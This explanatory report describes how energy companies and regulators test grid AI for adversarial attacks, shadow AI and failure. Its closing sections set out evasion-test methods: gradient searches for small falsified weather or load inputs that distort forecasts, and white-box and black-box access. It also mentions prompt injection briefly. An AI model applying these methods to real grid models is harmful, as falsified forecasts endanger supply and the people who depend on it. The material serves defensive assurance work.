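# Testing AI in the energy sector for adversarial attacks, shadow AI and recovery from failure

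## How energy companies use AI and what can go wrong

Energy companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast demand, spot failing equipment, detect intruders on their networks and advise the people who run the grid. Most of these systems are models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from patterns in past data and only partly from rules written by engineers. Testing them is a branch of assurance, the gathering of evidence that a system is safe and secure enough for a stated use. It draws on the long experience of power engineers in planning for equipment failures and of security testers in attacking computer systems to find their weaknesses. AI makes both kinds of work harder because nobody can tell from a model's code how it will respond to a new input.

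### How a power grid runs

A grid stores very little energy in its wires, so power stations must generate as much as customers consume, second by second. The frequency of the alternating current (50 hertz in Europe, 60 in North America) drops when consumption exceeds generation and rises when generation exceeds consumption. Equipment tolerates only small deviations, and beyond them automatic devices start to disconnect customers or generators to protect the rest of the system.

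To keep electricity supply and demand in balance, planners first forecast the next day's demand hour by hour from the weather, the calendar and recent consumption. They then schedule power stations in advance, because a large steam plant may need many hours to start. During the day, dispatchers adjust the output of the running plants every few minutes, usually using the cheapest available power that the lines can carry. A forecast that is too low leaves them short of plants that are ready to run, while one that is too high raises costs.

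Dispatchers also need to know what the grid is doing now. Meter readings alone are not enough, because some are wrong or late and some places have no meter. State estimation calculates the voltages and power flows that best fit all the readings under the physical laws of the network. For example, meters might show 60 megawatts (MW) flowing into a substation that consumes no power, and 35 MW and 10 MW flowing out on its two other lines. At least one reading must be wrong, and the software can use readings from elsewhere on the network to work out which one is probably at fault. In a false data injection attack, an attacker tries to get past this check with falsified grid measurements, so that operators or software misjudge the state of the grid.

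Protection systems work much faster, with no person involved. Relays beside the lines measure current and voltage. When a reading crosses a threshold, they open a circuit breaker, often within a tenth of a second, to stop a short circuit from destroying equipment or spreading.

Control room operators monitor the grid, direct switching and restore service after faults. Choi (2026), in *Control Room of the Future*, calls the operator the "brain of the grid". Even ordinary weather can set off a great many alarms, as Kroposki (2025) points out in *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations*. Much of the current interest in AI for control rooms comes from the need to deal with these alarms.

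### Office IT and operational technology

A utility runs two kinds of computing. Information technology (IT) handles its email, billing, staff records and documents. Operational technology (OT) monitors and controls physical equipment such as substations and turbines. When IT fails, a company loses time, money or confidential data, whereas an OT failure can black out customers, wreck a transformer that takes years to replace, or kill a line worker. OT engineers therefore put safety and continuous operation ahead of confidentiality, and they keep equipment in service for decades. They cannot install a security patch whenever one appears, or run an attack tool on a live substation. For these reasons, much of the testing in this field takes place on a testbed, a controlled environment where people can attack a system or make it fail without harming real operations.

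Office networks and control systems are connected. The attackers who cut off power in parts of Ukraine in 2015 got into office networks first, then crossed to the control systems. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026) cites that attack, and another on Ukraine's grid in 2016, as evidence that attackers can use access to computers to cause large-scale physical consequences. The report describes the modern grid as three tightly coupled layers: physical equipment, information, and markets and decisions. AI tends to add links between these layers. A load forecaster may run on an office server, take weather data from an outside supplier, and pass its forecasts to the software that schedules power stations.

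### Models that predict, models that advise, systems that act

The energy sector has used AI for decades. Kroposki traces its development from expert systems, which imitated the decisions of a human specialist, through machine learning to large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text, answer questions and follow written instructions. For testing, how a model's output is used matters more than the model's age or type.

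Predictive models are the most familiar kind. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, a collection of trade reporting, mentions load forecasting, weather forecasting and vegetation management (keeping trees away from power lines). Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, says it uses AI to identify potential equipment problems before they affect customers, and the New York Power Authority has used it to analyse drone data. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) adds another use, ranking maintenance jobs. Fault and intrusion detectors are also predictive models, since they predict whether a pattern of readings or network traffic is normal or suspicious. In all these cases someone can eventually check the prediction against what happened, although this may take time, and a well-hidden intrusion may never be discovered.

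Other models give a recommendation, an explanation or a draft to a person who decides. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the operator of the main Texas grid, describes machine-learning tools that give operators recommendations in real time. LLMs have added more tools of this kind. In March 2026 the Electric Power Research Institute, EPRI (2026), demonstrated an application called aLLarMa, in which an operator types a question in plain English, the software searches alarm and network data, and an LLM explains the results. The 2026 version also suggests basic actions. EPRI says that the design keeps operational data apart from the LLM and that its guardrails "eliminate hallucinations", meaning the confident false statements that LLMs sometimes produce. That is a strong claim for any system in which an LLM writes the explanation, and EPRI's presentation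 gives no measured error rate to support it. A utility that wanted to adopt such a tool would have to test the claim.

At the same event, EPRI showed Raphson, an assistant for engineers who study the grid in simulation. The engineer sets an objective and the assistant drafts a scope of work for approval. Several agents (AI systems that take actions through software tools) then set up batches of simulations, fix simple modelling problems and write the report. The agents act only on a simulated grid, so a mistake can affect real equipment only if an engineer accepts the study and changes a setting because of it.

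Systems that act on the real grid without a person approving each step are harder to find in public accounts. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, Khan (2026), chief strategy officer of PJM, lists many possible uses of AI, from planning outages to assessing the health of transformers. PJM operates the grid across much of the eastern United States. The only tool he names as already deployed, HyperQ, helps staff review applications from generators that want to connect, and he says PJM is not talking about autonomous operation of the grid. Systems that act without approval are more likely to be found at the edges of the grid. Utility Dive includes demand response and the coordination of many small energy resources among the uses of deep learning at utilities. In such programmes, software often has to send the commands itself, because no operator could approve thousands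 of small adjustments to batteries and thermostats one at a time.

The boundaries between these groups depend on how people use the systems. A forecasting model is in effect acting if scheduling software takes in its forecasts automatically, and so is an advisory tool if a tired operator accepts every suggestion. Anyone who classifies a system for testing should follow its output to the first point at which a person could realistically stop it.

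The International Society of Automation (2025) draws a further distinction, which applies to all three groups, between generative AI, which produces text or images, and classical machine learning. It proposes "bright-line criteria" to help regulators treat them differently. The distinction also affects testers. They can score a load forecast against the load that followed, but somebody has to judge a written explanation, because it can be worded in many acceptable ways and many subtly wrong ones.

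### The 2024 assessment and what has changed since

An early map of the subject came with the U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE Delivers Initial Risk Assessment on Artificial Intelligence for Critical Energy Infrastructure* (2024). The department's cybersecurity office prepared the assessment with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, under an executive order of President Biden. It sorted the uses of AI in critical energy infrastructure into ten broad groups and the risks into four categories, and the categories are still a good way into the subject:

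- *Unintentional failure modes of AI.* The model errs with no attacker involved, for instance when a forecaster meets weather unlike any in its training data.
- *Adversarial attacks against AI.* Someone deliberately tries to make the system give wrong output or reveal information. The attacker may alter the inputs of a finished model (evasion) or corrupt the data from which it learns (data poisoning).
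- *Hostile applications of AI.* Attackers use AI of their own against the company, which may itself use none.
- *Compromise of the AI software supply chain.* The weakness arrives inside a model, a code library or a dataset that the company obtained from somebody else.

Hostile applications of AI are mainly a problem for ordinary cyber defence. The other three categories of risk concern the company's own AI. Shadow AI, meaning AI tools or features used in an organisation without its knowledge or approval, is not a separate category, but it can introduce any of those three risks without anyone having checked for them.

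The policy around the assessment has changed a good deal. President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems*, which describes the AI security programme known as AI-FORTS, now calls AI "integral" to how the sector plans, operates, monitors and defends its infrastructure. Public money is going into tools used closer to operations. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the department's Genesis Mission funds AI to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reports that ERCOT and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are working on machine learning for the studies done before a new grid connection.

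Security advice has meanwhile become more specific. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), issued by nine agencies from seven countries and led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), covers only operational technology (OT). The risks it lists include drift, in which a model of a physical process gradually stops matching the plant, and AI that leads to a safety process being bypassed.

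### Why nobody can test AI exhaustively

Engineers can test some conventional software completely. One example is an interlock, a rule that stops anyone from earthing a line while it is live. If the rule reads ten on-off signals, there are 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible combinations, and an engineer can run every one. Larger rule-based programs have far too many possible inputs for that, but testers can use the written rules to choose which inputs to try. If the code changes its behaviour only at 100 amps, a tester can try 99, 100 and 101 and reason about the rest.

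Both methods fail for a learned model. Suppose a load forecaster reads the hourly loads of the past week, which is 168 numbers, and each number can take only 100 different values. There are then 100<sup>168</sup>, or 10<sup>336</sup>, possible inputs. The code contains no list of thresholds to show which inputs matter, because the model's behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numerical weights set during training, and two nearly identical inputs can produce quite different outputs. LLMs are even harder to test. A request of 100 word fragments from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10<sup>470</sup> possible forms, and an LLM can answer the same request differently the second time. Mathematical tools can prove that the output of a small network stays within limits for every input in a stated range. Such a proof is useful where feasible, but it does not cover conditions outside that range.

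Those conditions occurred in Texas in February 2021, when record cold drove demand to 69 gigawatts. Kroposki compares this with a typical winter peak of 57 gigawatts and an "extreme" winter peak of 67. A forecasting model's good scores on every earlier Texas winter would have been little evidence that it could predict demand in that one.

Testers therefore estimate the error rate from a sample of cases. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from a sample by a method that would capture the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. If an assistant makes 6 errors in 200 test cases, its measured error rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.4% to 6.4%.

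The calculation assumes that the test cases resemble the inputs the system will receive in use. An attacker deliberately breaks that assumption. A flaw that appears once in a million ordinary inputs hardly matters in daily operation, but an attacker who finds it may be able to exploit it every time. A low error rate on ordinary cases is therefore weak evidence that a system is secure, and testers need separate methods to find failures an attacker could cause.

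### Three questions and an example utility

An attacker may be able to manipulate an AI system if they can change the measurements it reads or the data it learns from. If the system is an LLM, they can also hide instructions in documents it reads (prompt injection). Whether a wrong output disturbs the grid depends on how it is used, and an output that nobody uses does no harm.

An energy company may be using AI that it does not know about. Staff may use a public chatbot for a work task, and a supplier may add an AI feature to software that the company bought years earlier. Utility Dive reports that on 17 September 2026 New York's Public Service Commission gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to file a complete inventory of their AI uses, but a utility can list only the uses it has found.

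Energy companies need to be able to keep operating and recover when AI fails. Even a model that resists every attack can become unavailable, drift, or give bad advice when conditions are worst. The company then needs a fallback (conventional software, a fixed rule or a manual procedure) and staff who still know how to use it. It also needs records detailed enough to work out what went wrong. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. This is one person's judgement rather than a survey finding, but if it is even partly right, many companies would struggle to tell whether a model had been manipulated or had simply made a mistake.

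The worked examples all use one invented company, the example utility. Its customers draw 1,000 MW at peak, and it has 2,000 staff. It knows of two AI systems in its operations. One is a machine-learned load forecaster, which predicts the next day's demand for each hour. If the forecast for the peak is 4% too low, the utility must find another 40 MW at short notice. The other is an LLM assistant that drafts switching plans, the ordered steps by which crews disconnect a piece of equipment, earth it, work on it and bring it back into service. The assistant cannot operate a switch, and an engineer checks every draft. But a plan with a missing step can look normal, and if the engineer overlooks the gap, a crew may start work on a line that is still live. The company does not yet know whether any staff also paste network diagrams into a public chatbot.

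## Who tests energy AI and what the rules require

The example utility could have its own staff test its load forecaster and switching assistant. It could also hire a red team (authorised testers who attack a system to find its weaknesses) or apply to one of a handful of public programmes, all of which are voluntary. The binding rules mostly concern results, such as keeping the supply on and treating customers fairly, and few of them mention AI. In Britain and North America, an energy company can probably meet every rule that applies to it without ever running a test attack on its own models.

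### The American laboratory programmes

AI-FORTS is the broadest of the public programmes. The office that prepared the 2024 risk assessment runs it with the national laboratories and with utilities. The U.S. Department of Energy divides the work into three pillars:

- *Secure From AI* deals with attackers who use LLMs and other AI tools against energy infrastructure. It includes developing evaluation and stress-testing methods to anticipate such attacks.
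- *Secure With AI* gives defenders AI tools of their own, for example to spot intruders, to see what is on a control network, or to keep operating while an attacker is still inside.
- *Secure AI* hardens the AI that companies use to operate, control or defend energy systems.

The third pillar is the relevant one for a utility worried about its own models, but the department describes it most briefly. The stress-testing the department mentions falls under the first pillar, which covers attackers who use AI. Methods built for that purpose may not show whether a falsified meter reading can distort a model's forecast. No pillar deals specifically with models that fail without an attack, although such failures were the first category in the 2024 assessment.

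According to the department, laboratories help develop the tools, utilities and other OT operators pilot them, and universities contribute research. A company that wants to join writes to the office. The programme's page does not specify what the company would hand over, who would test it or who would see the results. A utility's lawyers would want to know this before it joined, because a list of ways to fool its forecasting system would be useful to an attacker and embarrassing to the utility if a regulator saw it.

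Idaho National Laboratory, a Department of Energy laboratory, has tested industrial control systems for many years and focuses more on individual products. Its AMARANTH project provides a testbed for AI. Its TAIGR project is modelled on CyTRICS (Cyber Testing for Resilient Industrial Control Systems), an older programme that tests the digital components of grid equipment.

Under CyTRICS, manufacturers volunteer their products. Laboratory staff give priority to components that are widely used or whose compromise would do the most harm. They list the hardware and software inside each one, including parts the manufacturer bought from other suppliers, and look for weaknesses. They tell the manufacturer about any weakness first, so that it can prepare a fix before others find out.

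Many utilities buy the same few products, so one laboratory test of a supplier's model could help all of them, including small companies that cannot afford a red team. But a supplier may retrain its load forecaster on each customer's data, whereas a relay of a given type runs the same code in every substation. A weakness the laboratory finds in one copy of the forecaster may be absent from another, and retraining may introduce a weakness into a copy that passed. A TAIGR-style result is therefore good evidence about the version tested but weaker evidence about the version in a particular control room.

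### Ofgem's Reg Lab and technical sandbox

Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, runs an AI Reg Lab (short for regulatory laboratory), which it describes as a table-top exercise. A licensed energy company, with a technology partner if it has one, brings a real or hypothetical use of AI. A panel of independent experts discusses with them how well that use meets energy regulation and Ofgem's own guidance, currently *Ethical AI use in the energy sector (version 2)* (2026). Ofgem piloted the sessions in February 2025 and made them permanent that October, at intervals of about four months.

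The session of 25 February 2026 dealt with a generative AI system that a company was piloting in critical national infrastructure. According to Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026), the system would sort and structure old equipment records, fill gaps in them, and arrange the equipment into a hierarchy of assets and their parts. The company eventually wanted to use the cleaned records to predict failures and build a digital twin, a computer model that mirrors real equipment.

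The participants were most clearly worried about the system filling gaps in records. For example, if the record of a 40-year-old transformer lacks its insulation type, the system might infer it from similar transformers nearby. The inference may well be right, but if it looks just like an inspector's entry in the database, a maintenance model will later treat it as fact, and so will the engineer who reads the model's advice. The participants wanted the system to label its inferences, give a confidence level for each, and log every change with the reason for it. They also wanted criteria for validating this synthetic data and protecting it from manipulation.

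They also raised security concerns, especially where a company builds on a public or off-the-shelf LLM. They asked how the company would find and manage weaknesses in a model it had not built, and whether confidential data could leak between customers sharing a cloud service. Some concerns were about people, such as whether operators would have the skill and standing to challenge the system's output.

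These are sensible questions, but nobody in a Reg Lab attacks the system, so the session produced no error rate or list of successful attacks. Ofgem publishes the findings without naming the company or giving any endorsement, and says they reflect the participants' views, not its own. Other companies can use the findings as a checklist, but can't learn from them how good the asset-data system was.

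A later session, in July 2026, covered investment decisions in critical infrastructure. AMO's *Ofgem AI Reg Lab*, a summary by a trade body for meter operators, concludes that AI should support human decisions, not replace them. Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab High level findings for licensees and stakeholders* (2026) describes the aim as a "human-led, AI-assisted decision environment".

Ofgem has a separate scheme for technical testing, the AI technical sandbox. It consulted on the scheme from 26 January to 20 March 2026 and received 32 responses. Ofgem's *AI technical sandbox consultation outcome* (2026), published on 3 June, confirmed that a 12-month pilot would go ahead. Selected participants will test defined uses of AI away from live systems, on representative data and against criteria agreed beforehand. The pilot will have one or more testing rounds, each with its own application stage. Ofgem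 aimed to start in late autumn 2026, provided that the guidance for participants and the governance were ready, and to publish the lessons by the end of 2027.

Respondents pressed for realistic tests of AI within the whole workflow, including data feeds and staff procedures, because a model can perform well alone and still cause trouble when its output arrives late or in a form that operators misread. They saw access to data as a main obstacle and suggested artificial datasets, which would also let testers create rare events on demand. They asked for stricter requirements where AI affects critical infrastructure. Ofgem kept the design largely unchanged and promised to address these points in the detailed guidance. Taking part will not count as approval, and a successful test will not show that a system complies with the rules or is fit to deploy.

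| Programme | Who may take part | What they submit | Who runs the tests | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-FORTS | Laboratories, utilities, other OT operators, universities | Not specified | Laboratories help develop tools; utilities pilot them | Not specified |
| CyTRICS (the model for TAIGR) | Manufacturers of grid equipment | Hardware and software | National laboratories | The manufacturer first |
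| AI Reg Lab | Licensed companies and their partners | A real or hypothetical use of AI | Nobody; an expert panel leads a discussion | Participants; the public gets anonymous findings |
| AI technical sandbox | Participants whom Ofgem selects | A defined use of AI | Participants, under the regulator's lead | Ofgem and participants; the public gets general lessons |

None of these schemes would certify the example utility's switching assistant. The Reg Lab would help while the design could still change, and the sandbox would help once the utility had a working version. If the assistant came from a supplier, a laboratory programme could examine the product once for all its customers.

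### Guidance backed by general duties

Ofgem's guidance on AI sets out good practice and creates no new obligations. The regulator considers the existing rules adequate to govern AI but says it may change its approach as the technology develops. Energy companies' licences do contain binding conditions, and Ofgem warns that using AI does not excuse a breach. It can impose penalties of up to 10% of turnover. Under competition law, which a company might break through its pricing or trading model, penalties can reach 10% of global turnover, and a court can disqualify directors for up to 15 years. Companies that run essential services also have legal duties covering the security of their networks and information systems.

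A British company is responsible for what its AI does but can decide how to test it. The guidance still matters in practice because Ofgem may consider a company's use of recognised standards when it judges compliance. A company that had ignored published good practice would also find it harder to defend itself after an accident.

Ofgem expects rigorous testing before use, in proportion to the risk, but accepts that nobody can fully test an AI system and that the overall uncertainty of an AI component may be impossible to determine. It concludes that much of the reliability will have to come from the equipment and people around the model. A company should therefore work out how the model might fail, check that the rest of the system can contain the failure, watch for drift (for instance, by comparing the model with conventional software) and plan for recovery. Ofgem also expects companies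 to consider training and technical controls against shadow AI. It sets no pass mark or minimum number of tests.

Testing a model alone can miss risks that depend on how people use it. Suppose the example utility's assistant leaves out a step in 2 of every 100 switching plans, and the engineer who checks them catches nine in ten of these gaps. Then 2 plans in every 1,000 reach a crew with a step missing. If the engineer reads less carefully after a year of mostly good drafts and catches only six in ten, that rises to 8 in every 1,000, even though the model has not changed. Ofgem lists changing trust in AI among the things that can alter a system over time.

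North America also has binding general rules and separate, non-binding advice on AI. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, and breaking them can cost a US company more than $1 million per violation per day. These include the Critical Infrastructure Protection standards, which broadly cover computer systems whose loss or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes, whether or not they use machine learning. NERC has also issued a white paper on AI, which is not binding.

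An AI tool on such a system is subject to the same rules as the rest of the system. The company must control access to it, manage changes to it and, for more important systems, assess its vulnerabilities at least every 15 months. Other standards cover recovery. A conventional vulnerability assessment looks for problems such as unnecessary open ports, missing patches and badly protected accounts. A model with none of these problems can still give a dangerous answer when a measurement is slightly altered.

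The 15-minute test also excludes many AI systems. The example utility's forecaster predicts tomorrow's demand, so any harm from a bad forecast would develop over hours, and the switching assistant cannot operate any equipment. Both probably fall outside these standards, although a mistake by either could have serious consequences.

### New York's reporting order

New York's Public Service Commission voted in September 2026 to require utilities to report their AI use twice a year, in addition to the first inventory, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). Each utility must explain how it uses AI and whether each model is classical machine learning or generative AI. The commission's chairman, Rory Christian, said that AI had already brought New Yorkers some benefits but that new tools carry risks. Officials were concerned about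 privacy and about models that generate false information.

*New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) lists facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service among the uses that prompted the vote. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) calls the exercise an audit, but The News International describes only a duty to report. A utility could comply fully by listing models it has never tested. The order still gives the commission a basis it lacked for asking about particular systems and noticing when several utilities depend on the same one.

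The 60-day deadline for the first inventories passed on 16 November 2026. National Grid, one of the large utilities concerned, said after the vote that it would provide an inventory. Press reports have so far covered the order but not the utilities' filings, so it is too early to judge how much detail the commission will get.

Other states may not follow New York's approach. In March 2026 Arizona opened its own inquiry, whose purpose is more welcoming to AI. The Arizona Corporation Commission's *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson opens formal inquiry* (2026) describes it as research into using AI to deliver energy and water more efficiently and reliably.

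### The European Union's high-risk duties

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to making testing compulsory. It classes AI as high-risk when a company uses it as a safety component in managing or operating the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. Here, a safety component is one that protects equipment or people but is not needed for the system to function. Software that shuts down a transformer when it detects signs of fire would probably qualify. An ordinary load forecaster probably would not, and the Act excludes tools that serve only cybersecurity, such as intrusion detectors. The switching assistant is harder to classify because it is a drafting tool whose mistakes endanger crews, and lawyers would need to decide whether it qualifies.

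Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, document the design, build in automatic logging and human oversight, and test the system before putting it on the market. The Act also requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and names attacks that providers must guard against where relevant, including data poisoning and evasion. For AI in energy supply, the provider checks its own compliance without an outside body. A utility that only uses the system has lighter duties. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months.

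The Act originally set these duties to begin on 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on 2 December 2027. Utilities planning around the later date should check it against the amended law in the EU's Official Journal. Most systems already on the market when the duties begin will be exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Because the energy industry keeps equipment for decades, many systems could remain exempt for a long time.

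### How much testing companies report

Few figures exist on how many energy companies test their own AI by attacking it, a practice called red-teaming. The most direct comes from Kiteworks' *Data Security and Compliance Risk*, a brief based on a survey of 225 security, IT, compliance and risk leaders in the last quarter of 2025. In the energy and utility sector, 9% of respondents reported AI red-teaming, compared with 24% of the whole sample, 55% in defence and security, 34% in technology and 30% in financial services.

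The energy group had 22 members, so 9% means two people. To see how little two people can establish, imagine that the 22 were a random sample of energy companies and call the true share that red-teams *p*. The upper end of an exact 95% confidence interval is the value of *p* at which a sample of 22 would contain two or fewer red-teaming companies only 2.5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)<sup>22</sup> + 22*p*(1 − *p*)<sup>21</sup> + 231*p*<sup>2</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>20</sup> = 0.025

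The three terms are the chances of finding none, one and two, and the solution is *p* ≈ 0.29. The lower end is the value at which two or more would turn up only 2.5% of the time, which is about 0.01. The interval therefore runs from roughly 1% to 29%. (The usual textbook shortcut gives −3% to 21%, and the impossible negative value is a sign that the sample is too small for it.)

The whole sample's 24% lies inside that range. If energy companies red-teamed their AI at that rate, there would be about a 7% chance that a random sample of 22 included two or fewer that did. The survey is therefore weak evidence that energy companies lag behind other industries. It is decent evidence that most of them do not red-team their AI, because the top of the range is well below half.

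The interval is also valid only for a random sample, and the brief gives no reason to think the sample was random. Nearly all the organisations surveyed had more than 1,000 employees, so the survey includes few small municipal and cooperative utilities, which probably test less. Kiteworks also has a commercial interest in the results, because the widest gap it found in energy, 18% against 35%, was in the use of AI data gateways, a type of product that it markets. It overstates its findings when it describes 91% of energy organisations as "never conducting AI red-team exercises". The survey supports that only for 20 respondents, and only if those who reported no red-teaming had never tried it.

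The survey's other figures fit a plausible pattern, with the same reservations. Energy respondents were ahead of the full sample on controls that resemble ordinary compliance work, such as restricting access to datasets (50% against 35%), but behind on preparing for trouble. Only 14%, or three respondents, had playbooks for AI incidents, against 27% overall, and 18% monitored their models for drift, against 22%. These differences represent only a few people, and one extra respondent would move any of the energy figures by almost five percentage points.

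### Voluntary or compulsory testing

The main argument for leaving testing voluntary is that the methods are unsettled, so a legislator who set a standard now would be guessing at what to test and what counts as a pass. Ofgem argues that prescriptive rules would have to account for every eventuality, which is very difficult for a technology that changes this fast. Its call for evidence, *AI assurance* (2026), which ran from 17 June to 12 August 2026, listed red-teaming and adversarial testing among the possible methods, alongside documentation, monitoring and independent audit, but proposed no new requirements. The industry had already told Ofgem, among other problems, that there was no shared view of what evidence would be enough.

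Frontier Economics (2026), a consultancy, similarly advised in its response against prescribing universal error rates or setting up a new assurance regime before the evidence warranted one. Oxera, another consultancy, was more open to Ofgem developing a framework, provided it suited the economics and risks of the energy market.

Requiring tests by law could also make them worse. If the law prescribes a fixed set of attacks, suppliers will tune their models to resist those attacks, and real attackers will use others. A company that must send every result to its regulator also has a reason to test less thoroughly. The Reg Lab and CyTRICS both depend on companies volunteering their problems, and both offer some protection in return, the Reg Lab through anonymity and CyTRICS through early warning.

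One argument for compulsory testing is that a company that skips a red team exercise saves the whole cost, while its customers and others on the grid bear much of the harm from a blackout. Without a requirement, the company will tend to test less than they would want. The Kiteworks figures, though flawed, are consistent with this. A purely voluntary system also tends to attract careful companies and miss those with the most to hide.

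North America's grid reliability standards were still voluntary in August 2003, when a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Investigators found that companies had violated several of the standards. Congress responded with a 2005 law that made reliability standards mandatory, and the first of them became enforceable in 2007. This is strong evidence that voluntary rules can fail in this industry even when everyone knows them. The precedent applies less well to AI testing, because grid operators had spent decades working out the reliability rules before they became mandatory, and nobody has comparable experience with attacks on forecasting models.

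The two sides agree more about information than about testing. Frontier Economics opposes a new regime for now, but it thinks Ofgem can notice patterns across companies that share a model, data source or supplier, which no single company can do. To do that, Ofgem must know which models, data sources and suppliers each company uses. A duty to report, like New York's, would provide that information without requiring agreement on a test method first.

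Compulsory testing is easiest to defend where an AI system's output reaches the grid before anyone could realistically stop it. A rule limited to these systems could require a company to attack them and show the regulator the results, but let the company choose the attacks. The rule would cover the example utility's forecaster if scheduling software acted on the forecasts automatically, but not if a planner reviewed them every afternoon. The switching assistant would be exempt as long as engineers actually checked its drafts, and the utility would need evidence that they still caught the missing steps.

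## Testing forecasting and detection models with manipulated inputs

The usual way for a company to test its load forecaster against manipulated inputs is an evasion test, in which the tester leaves the trained model unchanged and searches for small input changes that cause large errors. The search must be systematic because random changes will miss nearly all the damaging ones. The same approach works on models that predict a number, such as tomorrow's demand, and on detectors that classify readings as normal or suspicious. Poisoned training data and leaked information need separate tests, and the US standards institute, NIST (2025), puts them in separate classes of attack.

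### The steps of an evasion test

The tester first decides what the attacker knows and which inputs they could change. A load forecasting model takes past loads from the company's own meters, but its temperature data often comes from an outside supplier. In *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025), as in most earlier studies, the attacker alters only the weather data, because it is more exposed than the other inputs.

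Testers next decide how large a change to the inputs to allow. A false temperature reading of 60 °C can ruin a forecast, but the simplest range check would catch it. A sensible limit is the largest change that the company's existing checks would let through.

The tester then searches within that limit for the change that does the most harm. Kortmann and Cramer (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, write the problem in its standard form, which in slightly simplified notation is:

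maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) over all *δ* with ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*

Here *x* is the true input, *δ* is the change, *f* is the model and *y* is the correct answer. *L* is the loss, a measure of error such as the sum of squared errors over the hours of the day. The condition ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* limits the size of the change to *ε*. In the simplest version, no single input may change by more than *ε*.

For a neural network, the search usually follows the gradient, the rate at which the error rises as each input changes. The software moves every input a small step in the direction that increases the error, pulls back any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats. Kortmann and Cramer took ten such steps against a network that forecasts German day-ahead electricity prices. They then removed changes that would reveal the attack, such as solar output at night or negative wind generation. Because a real attacker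 does not know tomorrow's price, Kortmann and Cramer used the model's own forecast, plus a little noise, in place of the correct answer. A company testing its model on past days can use the recorded outcomes.

Finally, the tester should compare the model's error on the altered inputs with its error on the true ones, and with its error after random changes of the same size. Without the random comparison, the tester can't tell whether the model is weak against deliberate manipulation or just sensitive to noisy data.

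A larger forecast error does not always lead to a worse decision. Kortmann and Cramer fed their distorted price forecasts into software that schedules factory production for the cheapest hours. When the changes were small enough to be hard to notice, the factories kept about 90% of their savings from shifting production. The harm depended on the direction of the price errors as well as their size. A forecast that is too high by the same amount all day still identifies the cheapest hours, but one that swaps cheap and expensive hours causes the software to schedule production when prices are high.

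### A worked example

Suppose the example utility's load forecaster uses a simple formula for the peak hour:

forecast = 0.5 × yesterday's load + 0.3 × last week's load + 8 MW per °C × temperature + a constant

The utility's checks would miss errors of up to 20 MW in either load and up to 1 °C in the temperature. Each input can then shift the forecast by up to its weight times its largest undetected error.

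| Input | Weight | Largest change | Shift in forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yesterday's load | 0.5 | 20 MW | 10 MW |
| Last week's load | 0.3 | 20 MW | 6 MW |
| Temperature | 8 MW per °C | 1 °C | 8 MW |

An attacker who wants the forecast to be too low reduces all three inputs, and the shifts add up to 24 MW. Finding this worst case requires no search because the formula is linear. *QSTAformer* (2025), a study of models that assess voltage stability, explains that a linear model's output on an altered input is the original output plus the weights times the changes. The worst case occurs when the sign of each change is chosen so that they all push the output in the same direction.

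A shift of 24 MW is 2.4% of the utility's peak demand. If the forecast was already 16 MW too low for ordinary reasons, the attack would bring the shortfall to 40 MW.

Now suppose the errors have the same sizes, but a coin toss decides the sign of each. The eight possible combinations shift the forecast by 4, 8, 12 or 24 MW, up or down. The root-mean-square shift, a kind of average that gives large shifts more weight, is √(10² + 6² + 8²) = √200, or about 14 MW. By this measure, random errors shift the forecast a little over half as much as deliberate ones. A tester who tried random signs would soon find the worst case.

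The gap between worst-case and random errors widens with more inputs. Suppose the forecasting model instead used all 168 hourly loads from the past week, with equal weights that add up to 0.8. If every reading is 20 MW too low, the forecast falls by 0.8 × 20 = 16 MW. If the sign of each 20 MW error is random, most of the errors cancel out and the root-mean-square shift is 16/√168, or about 1.2 MW. For *n* inputs that each shift the forecast by *s*, the worst-case shift is *n* × *s*, which is √*n* times the root-mean-square shift of √*n* × *s* with random signs. A tester choosing signs at random would have about one chance in 4 × 10<sup>50</sup> of hitting the worst under-forecast.

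A company that tested this forecaster by adding random noise would wrongly conclude that it was very robust. The same test can mislead for neural networks because many of them, though nonlinear, respond almost linearly to small changes.

### Full access, query access and no access

In a test with full access, often called a white-box test, the tester has the model's code and weights and can calculate gradients directly. In a test with query access, the tester can only submit inputs and look at the outputs, and has to learn by trial which changes matter. A tester with no access builds a stand-in model from data that an outsider could obtain, attacks the stand-in, and tries the same changes on the real model. The changes often work on both, because models trained for the same task on similar data tend to learn similar patterns. (The terms vary. Query access and no access both count as black-box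 testing, and some researchers add a grey-box category for partial knowledge.)

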